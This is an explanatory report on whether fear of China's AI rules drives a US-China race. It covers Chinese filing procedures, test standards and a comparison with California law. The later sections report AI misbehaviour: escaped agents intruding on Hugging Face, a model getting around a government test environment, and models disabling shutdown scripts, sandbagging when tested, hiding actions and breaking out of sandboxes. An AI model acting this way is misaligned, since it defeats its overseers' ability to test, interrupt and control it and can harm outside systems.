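# Misperceptions of rival states' AI regulation as a driver of racing

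## What is the argument that regulating AI hands the lead to China?

The race argument is that a country should reject or weaken rules on artificial intelligence (AI) because a rival, usually China, will not hold back its own developers and will overtake it. President Donald Trump made a short version of this argument on May 21, 2026, when he called off an executive order that would have set up voluntary government testing of the most powerful AI models before their release. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Twelve days later he signed a slimmer version of the order.

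China has its own AI rules. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations there and calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world (*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). But their first aim was to protect the country's censorship, and they don't necessarily restrain the kinds of AI that worry safety researchers. An outsider could therefore wrongly assume either that China has no AI rules or that its rules already restrain the most dangerous systems.

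### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The rival will not restrain itself.
2. Our rules would slow our own developers.
3. Falling behind the rival would be worse than the harm the rules would prevent.
4. So we should not adopt the rules.

Restraint here means limits that a state puts on its own AI developers, or that developers accept, and that somewhat reduce their speed or freedom. Of the argument's claims, only the claim that the rival will not restrain itself is about the rival's regulation. The claim that American rules would slow American companies can be assessed without knowing Chinese law, and the claim that falling behind would be terrible depends on what a lead in AI is worth.

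Most critics have challenged parts of the argument that don't concern Chinese rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes three assumptions behind the race argument: that a lead won by deregulating would last, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. These objections don't establish whether China restrains its own AI development.

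How much regulation slows AI companies depends heavily on the rule. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, reportedly warned Trump on the morning the signing of a draft AI order was cancelled that voluntary testing could become a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who report this in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, wanted the order signed but concede that the draft's ninety-day testing window was a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a much smaller effect. Alexander puts the safety tests in recent state bills at about $25 million for a company whose next training run might cost $25 billion or more. He then multiplies by ten, to 1% of the training bill, because people at AI companies said that staff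 time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests. With another 1% for future rules, he calculates that a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

These two estimates don't quite meet. Alexander's is mostly a sum of money, while the ninety days are time, and a company that has to wait ships later however rich it is. (It can go on training its next model in the meantime, which softens the blow.)

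People disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth. Trump's view is that "whoever wins AI wins," as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in September in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. If that is literally true, hardly any safety rule is worth even a small risk of coming second. Arbel and Tokson (2026) answer in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI has no finish line and that ideas leak to competitors. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Abiri cites a public ranking on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But Sheehan wrote in June 2026 that American companies had since regained some of their advantage, thanks to far more capital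 and computing power. Arbel and Tokson also discuss whether an early lead might compound if AI systems improve themselves. They doubt it would last even then, but that is a forecast about technology, which evidence about Chinese regulation can't confirm or refute.

The remaining claim, that China will not restrain itself, can mean either that China places few limits on its AI developers now or that it would add none if the United States limited its own developers first. A list of Chinese regulations is direct evidence of the current limits but only weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to American ones.

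China largely caught up with the United States during the same four years in which it had the heavier rules, and Sheehan takes this as evidence that regulation and competition are compatible. A supporter of the race argument can reply that rules which slowed China so little are not much of a restraint, so they offer little reassurance that China is holding back. China's rise also does not prove that the rules had no effect on its speed. Sheehan himself credits the rise mainly to talent, money and engineering, and nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules.

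### Five ways to be wrong about a rival's rules

A misperception is a belief about another state's actions, abilities or intentions that differs from what the evidence available at the time supports. For example, a guest who wears shorts to a restaurant despite a sign on the door asking for long pants has misperceived the dress code. If the owner made up the code that afternoon and told nobody, the guest is wrong but has not misperceived anything. The political scientist Robert Jervis makes the same allowance for governments in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), where he writes that a view that later proves false may have had as much evidence behind it as the correct one, or even more.

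People can be wrong about whether a rival state has AI rules, what the rules cover, how strictly officials enforce them, why the government made them, and how they will change. They can be right about one of these and still be badly wrong about another.

Some people in Washington knew early on that China had AI rules, but they took different sides in the argument over regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place." *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) recounts that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called China's efforts a wake-up call. He worried that China would write the world's rules if America wrote none.

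The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has drafted and administered most of China's AI rules. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical standards that turn the general wording of those rules into tests a company can carry out. Any comprehensive national AI law would have to go through the legislature, the National People's Congress. An outsider who looks for a Chinese counterpart to the European Union's AI Act, one broad law for all uses of the technology, will not find one and may conclude that China does not regulate AI.

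Content controls are rules on what an AI system may say or show, including China's political censorship. Frontier safety rules address severe dangers from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. A country can strictly enforce content controls and still be exposed to these dangers.

Sheehan reports that companies in China must put thousands of questions on sensitive topics to a chatbot before offering it to the public, and the bot must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them. The American state bills that Alexander describes would instead require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, check whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons, and tell the government if so. The Chinese test takes more labor, and a person who measured restraint by labor alone would conclude that China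 was well ahead on safety. Still, an office that can make companies test for forbidden speech could in principle make them test for weapons knowledge. Sheehan makes a similar point about all of China's disclosure and audit tools, which other governments could use for quite different ends.

Foreign analysts often treat Chinese AI regulations as "meaningless pieces of paper," in Sheehan's phrase, on the grounds that the Communist Party can ignore its own rules whenever it likes. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, argues more carefully that Beijing is deliberately lenient to give its companies a short-term edge. Yet when the rules on generative AI took effect, some companies waited months for permission to launch, and others gave up on chatbots and moved into industrial software. Enforcement may have been strict in some years and lenient in others. Sheehan thinks it has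 become much smoother as regulators have learned how the technology works, so a belief that was accurate in 2023 could be out of date now.

Sheehan's 2023 paper on China's AI rules puts control of information first among Beijing's motives, followed by reducing the harm AI does to people in China (such as delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets) and leading the world in the technology. Outsiders tend to overrate another motive, the prestige of writing the world's AI rules, which Sheehan considers a "nice-to-have." A government that censors chatbots to protect its hold on power will presumably keep doing so whatever Washington decides, and its diligence about censorship is poor evidence that it would match American limits on anything else.

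The CAC issued a very demanding draft of its rules on generative AI in April 2023, but the final text in July was much looser. Someone who had read only the draft would have thought China stricter than it turned out to be. Since then the government has extended its rules to the labeling of AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses. Specialists also find it hard to predict where the rules are heading. In 2023 Sheehan expected a comprehensive national law in the years ahead, but by 2026 he said China had instead adopted a series of narrow regulations.

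### From a belief to a race

Mistakes about a rival's regulations are usually thought dangerous because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The other state may respond in kind, and both can end up worse off without either wanting conflict. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Its example among states is the British navy, which Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open but which unavoidably threatened any country with a coast or overseas trade.

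Scrapping a safety test for American models to field powerful systems sooner is more threatening to China than keeping the test, which threatens nobody in Beijing. The race argument can therefore do damage even when the people who make it only want to be safe.

Racing means developing or deploying AI faster, or with fewer safeguards, than a state or firm would choose if it did not fear a rival. For a misperception to cause it, several things have to happen in order:

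belief about the rival → argument at home → policy decision → rival's reaction

Any step in the chain can fail, and the chain can also start with something other than Chinese regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." If he is right, the important mistake is about what China wants, and knowing the CAC rules perfectly would do little to correct it.

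People can also make this argument when fear of China isn't what motivates them. Alexander notes that Sacks opposed safety rules for fear of China while working to loosen controls on the sale of advanced chips, which Alexander thinks would help China far more than any safety law. Defenders of chip sales reply that exports keep China from learning to make its own, so this is not proof of bad faith, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that the stated fear is the real motive. The same caution applies to decisions. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, one source told reporters that Trump had dropped the May order because he "just hates regulation." If that was the whole reason, he would have dropped it even if China had never come up. Calling the cancellation racing requires some idea of what Trump would have done without a rival to worry about, which is hard to know.

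The rival's reaction is the link in the causal chain where it is most tempting to accept weak evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and for keeping advanced chips out of China's hands. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. So Chinese officials and state media can interpret a call for restraint as a plan to contain China. But these were angry words about one executive's essay. To complete the chain, Beijing would have to loosen a rule or speed up a program because of a decision in Washington.

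Arbel and Tokson argue that believing in a race can help create one, because each side's investment gives the other more evidence that the race is real. A claim about China that is false one year may therefore be true a few years later, so whether it is a misperception depends on when someone made it.

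## What do China's rules on algorithms and generative AI require?

Five sets of binding rules on algorithms and AI took effect in China between March 2022 and January 2026. They cover recommendation feeds, synthetic media, chatbots and the labeling of AI-generated content, and the latest amended the country's main cybersecurity law. Nearly all the duties fall on companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a powerful model but does not release it has hardly any.

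### Who has to file

The more demanding duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities." A 2018 CAC regulation, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), defines the phrase. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and similar features, as well as any other service that gives people a channel for voicing opinions or could move the public to take a particular action. A recipe website would probably not be covered unless it added a chat room.

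Companies covered by the 2018 regulation must assess their own security before launching a service and send the report to the local internet regulator and the police. The assessment covers whether they verify users' identities, log what users post and can help the police with investigations, as well as the "risk of losing control over social mobilization." DigiChina notes that the potential to destabilize public opinion is a key part of what Beijing means by cybersecurity.

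The phrase was defined in 2018, when few people were thinking about chatbots. The Interim Measures, China's binding 2023 regulation on generative AI services offered to the public, reuse it without defining it again, so its reach depends on officials, who seem to read it broadly. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, spoke with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the phrase generally covers every generative AI product open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and models that outside programmers can connect to their own software. Industry insiders also told stories of regulators applying it to products meant only for business customers.

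### Recommendation feeds and deepfakes

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022. Sheehan traces them to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The apps' algorithms chose what each reader saw, and the party feared losing its power to set the agenda. The provisions use "recommendation" loosely, and the full text in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) also covers search filters, rankings, programs that dispatch delivery drivers, and programs that generate content.

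Several of the provisions resemble European consumer law. Article 17 lets users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and delete the tags a platform has attached to them. Other articles forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits, and algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending. Platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest. Platforms must also fill their front pages and trending lists with material that fits "mainstream value orientations."

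Article 24 set up the algorithm registry. Within ten working days of starting a service, a covered company must report its name, what the service does, the type of algorithm and the results of a self-assessment. Sheehan writes that developers must also disclose which datasets they trained the algorithm on, and that the public sees only a shortened version of the entry. Officials have thirty working days to issue a filing number, and under Article 25 they are supposed to issue it whenever the papers are complete. Because the company files after launch, the registry as written requires it to notify the government but not to get permission. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment.

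A company that fails to file gets a warning. If it refuses to correct the failure, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000 at most), and officials must order it to suspend updates temporarily. The fine would barely affect ByteDance, but the suspension would hurt a news app much more.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed on January 10, 2023. According to Sheehan, the technology company Tencent popularized this term as a more neutral name for deepfakes. The CAC and two ministries completed the text in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even so, the definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) is broad enough to cover chatbots, since it includes question-and-answer dialogue. (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws.)

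These rules require a provider to check users' real identities, for instance by phone or identity card number, and to label content that could mislead people. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get consent from the people concerned. Companies that only supply the technology to other businesses must also file. Bit Wise cites the search company Baidu, which filed once for its consumer chatbot ERNIE and again for the version it sells to businesses.

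App stores have to check whether a deep synthesis app has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. This may do more than the fines to make small companies file, because a chatbot that no store carries has trouble finding users.

### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI, in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), included at least one requirement that no developer could meet: generated content had to be "true and accurate," although language models were known for making things up. Under the final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies are to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, so a company can comply even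 if its chatbot is sometimes wrong.

Most of the other changes also favored the companies. The draft gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final Interim Measures make retraining one of several remedies and set no deadline, though companies must now report the content to the authorities. They also replace the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan with references to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn a company, criticize it publicly, order corrections and finally suspend the service.

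Some of the loosening had less effect than it appears to. The final text drops the draft's real-name registration clause, but the deep synthesis rules already required such registration. The draft also required a security assessment for every generative product offered to the public, while the final text requires one only for services with public opinion properties. Regulators treat nearly all public chatbots as having those properties, so the change exempted few of them.

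The exemption for private use is more significant. The draft's scope clause mentioned research and development and had no exemption for private work. Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese company can therefore train a model of any size, use it in its own research and sell it abroad without being subject to the Interim Measures. Bit Wise thought some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for approval at home.

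The political requirements remained in place for services offered to the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values," an official list of twelve that includes prosperity and friendliness. It forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and the same paragraph also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information." Article 17 requires services with public opinion properties to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. Someone who read only Article 17 would conclude that a chatbot goes through the same light procedure as a shopping feed.

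The Interim Measures took effect on August 15, 2023. Seven government bodies signed them, including the ministries for science and for public security. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" management, and several other articles encourage companies to innovate and share computing power.

### Labels and larger fines

Since September 1, 2025, AI-generated content in China has needed two kinds of label. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels in a file's metadata, which name the company that produced the content. Social media platforms have to check the metadata of what people upload. They tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if they find an implicit label, that it may be AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and that it is suspected to be AI-generated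 if the platform's own checks find traces of AI.

Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it themselves. The company must then keep a record for six months. A technical standard on how to make the labels accompanies the rules, and Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes the standard as mandatory.

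Large companies responded quickly. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, the video app Douyin and others had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. Text that users copy from the chatbot of Zhipu, another AI developer, now carries a disclaimer. Some false information still circulated without AI labels, and a law firm's monthly digest, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), lists a crackdown on it by internet regulators in February 2026.

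The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) summarizes the article as state support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power. The article also calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. These are all tasks for the government, and the article gives companies no specific new duty.

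The fines in the amended Cybersecurity Law matter more to a chatbot company. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), a network operator that fails to stop or remove prohibited information risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 2 million yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, and to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are particularly severe. The managers responsible can personally owe up to 1 million yuan. Because the Interim Measures refer officials to this law for penalties, the new amounts presumably apply to chatbots too. The highest is a hundred times the maximum fine the CAC proposed in its 2023 draft of the Measures.

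Regulators have kept adding narrower rules, including one on human-like companion chatbots that took effect in July 2026. That same month, China's main economic planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, according to the July issue of the Merits & Tree digest.

### From finished model to public chatbot

Suppose Heron, a fictional company in Hangzhou, has just trained a language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. So far, the Interim Measures haven't applied to it.

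Heron starts with the algorithm registry, where it fills in the online form, describes its algorithm and attaches a self-assessment. The lawyers and other sources that Bit Wise consulted in 2024 called this step relatively easy and largely a formality. If Heron were only registering a program that recommends sneakers, it would now be done.

A chatbot must also go through a second procedure, the generative AI filing, which none of the published regulations describes. It developed from officials' practice after the Interim Measures came into force. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." In 2024, sources disagreed about whether a company applied on its own initiative or waited for the CAC to ask.

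Heron sends its provincial internet regulator a thick file containing a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, the rules it gave to the people who labeled its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Heron also opens test accounts so officials can try the chatbot before anyone else does. Some lawyers said the CAC had handed this testing to outside agencies, but they couldn't say which.

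The testers' questions are secret, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be the main concern. If the testers asked about Taiwan and Heron's chatbot described it as a country, Heron would have to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of acceptable answers) and let the officials test it again. This can take several rounds. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may have to keep repeating the process for a long time.

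Once the officials are satisfied, the provincial regulator publishes the filing, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing later adds it to a national list. Heron must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in its app. The CAC reminds companies of this requirement in its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). If another company builds a homework helper on top of Heron's model, it can register with the local regulator instead of going through the full filing.

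After the launch, Heron also has to watch for forbidden content, report what it finds and cut off users who keep asking for it. Bit Wise's sources described regular contact between the CAC and the companies, much like the CAC's dealings with social media platforms.

### What the tests cover

Companies preparing a filing can use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), in May 2026. The "T" in the number marks the standard as recommended, but its introduction says that it supports filing and testing, so ignoring it would be risky. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft this standard for their own industry, along with a research institute of the police ministry.

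The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Its Appendix B recommends that a company write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum for each type.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
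| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless medical and financial answers | 20 |

Only three of the 31 types are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the state or the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and separatism or undermining national unity. Many countries would also list terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. Officials can choose to apply two other types, "false and harmful information" and the catch-all for anything else the law prohibits, to political speech. The other 23 types concern unfair treatment, business, individual rights and reliability.

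But counting types probably makes the tests look less political than they are. The minimums in the table account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and a company can use the other 870 for whatever it thinks the officials care about. The list of blocked keywords, which should have at least 10,000 entries, needs at least 200 for each type in the core socialist values group and 100 for each type of discrimination, but has no minimum for the other types. The testers also bring their own questions, and they would presumably worry more about an insult to the party leadership than about a trademark violation.

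The checks begin with the training data. Before a company collects text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy," the company may not collect from that source. The term mainly covers the first 29 types of content, all but the two about sensitive services. A large foreign news site could well exceed the limit on its political content alone. The company samples the data again after collecting it and then filters what is left. If inspectors read 4,000 random items, at least 96% should be clean.

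Testers then put at least 1,000 questions from the bank to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. Sheehan describes these answers as "correct", but the standard only checks whether an answer contains something forbidden, so a harmless answer with a wrong date could pass. The threshold applies to the model's answers before any filtering, and a company can add filters to catch some of the remaining 10%.

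A chatbot could get a perfect score on that test by refusing every question, so the standard limits refusals too. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously seek illegal content, and it must answer all others. Appendix B recommends two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer. Testers try at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those from the first and at most 5% of those from the second.

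A chatbot has to answer some questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. Heron therefore has to train its chatbot to give acceptable answers on sensitive topics, and can't just teach it to change the subject whenever China comes up. This training takes a good deal more work than blocking keywords.

It is uncertain how closely companies follow these rules. CSET doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The standard only calls for companies to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessments after a major model update, so a model could change a great deal after officials test it.

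### Registration or license?

Specialists disagree about how strict the system is, and Bit Wise quotes two who reached nearly opposite conclusions. Angela Huyue Zhang, the law professor who considers Beijing deliberately lenient, cites lawyers who saw many companies register their security assessments with local CAC offices without needing a license. Sheehan writes that regulators turned registration into "more like a licensing regime" by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The two accounts differ on whether the government decides which models reach the market or mostly just keeps track of them.

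The ChinaTalk interviews support Sheehan on this point. Officials got access to public chatbots before launch and could keep them offline until the answers improved. But Zhang's description fits the algorithm registry, which many companies go through without facing the harder procedure. It also fits the 2022 provisions as written, which require officials to accept complete papers within thirty working days. Part of the disagreement may come from the two procedures having nearly the same name in Chinese. The rules were also changing quickly at the time, and Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on several details.

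The government publishes only successful filings, so it is hard to say how many models the filing requirement has stopped. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had filed. The other 55% had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to release them to the public.

The number of approved services has grown fast since then. By August 2024 the CAC had accepted 190. By the end of 2025 there were 748, of which 446 had completed their filings that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The pace picked up during 2026, from 48 new services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September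 and October, according to the CAC. On October 31, 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 applications that had registered locally because they run on a model someone else had filed.

These numbers could mean that filing has become easier, or just that many more companies want to launch a chatbot. Other evidence suggests the first. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and lower its cost to companies. By February 2026 Beijing had completed filings for 216 models, more than any other place in China. Officials there said that month that they now gave applicants one-on-one guidance and had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This average probably leaves out companies that gave up, so the typical applicant may wait longer.

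Regulators have been tougher on products already in use. According to the Merits & Tree digest, the CAC announced in July 2026 that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content in the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to a shutdown. Three months later, the official lists still held only 2,200 services and applications, so unless the CAC counted many products more than once, most of the 14,000 had never filed or registered. The filing requirement evidently hasn't kept small, unregistered products off the Chinese internet.

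A well-known company with a public chatbot, by contrast, can't easily hide from the regulator. For such a company the system works as a license, and Sheehan's description fits better. Zhang's view better describes how officials use their power. They help companies through the process and have made it faster as the industry has grown.

Even the faster process, in Beijing, takes two months on average. That is not far short of the ninety-day testing window in the draft order that Trump called off in May 2026, though the Chinese tests are mostly about what a chatbot says.

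## Do Chinese rules restrain dangerous capabilities or mainly speech?

China's binding AI rules mainly restrict the content AI products provide to the public. They put almost no limit on how capable a model may become, or on what a company does with it before releasing it. Since 2024 Chinese officials have written a good deal about hacking, deception and loss of human control, but nearly all of it is nonbinding guidance.

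### What the binding rules leave out

Suppose Heron, the fictional company in Hangzhou, trains a second model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software. Heron doesn't release it, but uses thousands of copies to help design the next model. Since the public can't use the second model, the Interim Measures don't apply, Heron has nothing to file, and no official tests it. If a copy escaped and broke into a hospital's computers, ordinary laws against hacking would apply, but only after the damage was done.

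The same exemption covers training and research in general and, on paper, sales to other businesses. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 suggest why safety researchers care about the exemption, since neither problem was something a chatbot had told a customer. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), mentions that in July escaped OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) intruded on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a British government test environment.

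The rules don't cover the armed forces either, since they apply to services for the public. In a speech in New York in September, one of China's UN diplomats urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid an arms race, but the speech doesn't bind China's military. The European Union's AI Act also exempts military systems.

Regulators left at least some of this space open on purpose. According to *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, an early draft of the generative AI rules would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls, which would have set Chinese companies back by months. The final rules applied those controls only to output that the public could see. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the Times that China doesn't want strict laws to weaken companies' incentive to innovate.

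The remaining rules still burden developers, though most of the cost comes from policing speech. When the AI developer Zhipu filed to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, including a duty to block information the government considers illegal. It said it couldn't promise that regulators would always be satisfied.

### The comparison with California

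Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Times that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal requirements for testing before launch. California's new law makes companies prepare for the chance that their AI escapes human control or kills many people. Singer said the Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection.

The California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. It defines these roughly as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover models used only internally, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

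If Heron were a very large company in San Francisco, it would therefore have to document how it manages the risk from its hacking model, even though nobody outside the company can use it. But no Californian official would test the model, and Heron would choose its own danger thresholds. In Hangzhou, officials can keep Heron's chatbot offline for weeks, though mostly over answers about subjects like Taiwan. China's procedure is stricter, but California's targets the dangers that worry safety researchers.

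Restricting speech and restraining dangerous capabilities overlap somewhat. The Chinese tests cover terrorism and other illegal content as well as politics, so a chatbot that explained how to make nerve gas would presumably fail. That gives some protection against an ordinary user with bad intentions. However, the tests check which questions a model answers, and a model trained to refuse a question may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it.

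The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish their internal numbers (weights) so that anyone can run and alter them. Users can retrain these models to stop refusing requests. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI, noted in September 2026 that China was releasing its best models this way. Even if a chatbot passed every official Chinese test, a user abroad could still remove its safeguards the same week.

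### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Chinese regulators know about this problem. The national standards committee, TC260, writes in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair all the copies. TC260 released the framework on September 14, 2026. It developed the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

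The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is a voluntary benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. A company doesn't face a fine for disregarding it, but might have a harder time with its regulator later.

TC260's warnings about loss of control have become less speculative with each version. In the first, published in September 2024, TC260 said that nobody could rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In the second, a year later, it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second version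 as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

In the third version, TC260 reports that some models have already rewritten or disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to shut down, and kept working. Some recognized that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of their test environments to get a better score and intruded on real systems outside. TC260 lists such behavior among the ordinary defects of models, alongside making things up, and says that it makes AI harder to interrupt and test.

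In the preface, TC260 says it sees signs that AI development has begun to accelerate itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. It adds that people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. An American safety researcher could have written much the same passage. But watching is a weak remedy, and nothing in the preface would stop Heron from using its hacking model to design the next one.

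The framework distinguishes between cyberattacks by people using AI and attacks that AI carries out without instructions. AI lets an attacker with little skill give orders in everyday language. An agent pursuing a legitimate task might also overstep the rules, decide by itself to attack a computer system and, in the worst case, cause a large incident without warning.

TC260 wants risks graded by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed, with safeguards to match the grade. The intelligence criterion departs from the binding rules, which impose their strictest duties on services that could sway public opinion. That criterion could in principle cover Heron's secret model.

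The framework also has a section of safety guidelines for developing models and algorithms, a stage that the Interim Measures do not cover. This section takes up about two of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, while the annex on managing the risks of agents takes up nine.

The passages on catastrophe alone give a misleading picture of the document, though. Its opening principles make innovation the first priority. They also call for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that the norms don't exist yet. The listed safety risks include certain countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," so a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may be about rogue models, hackers, censorship or American trade policy.

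Officials admit they can't yet test for much of this. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical center, says in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The plan would combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot inspections by regulators. By July, the authorities had also begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models, though in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) describes its targets as problems such as data leaks and made-up answers.

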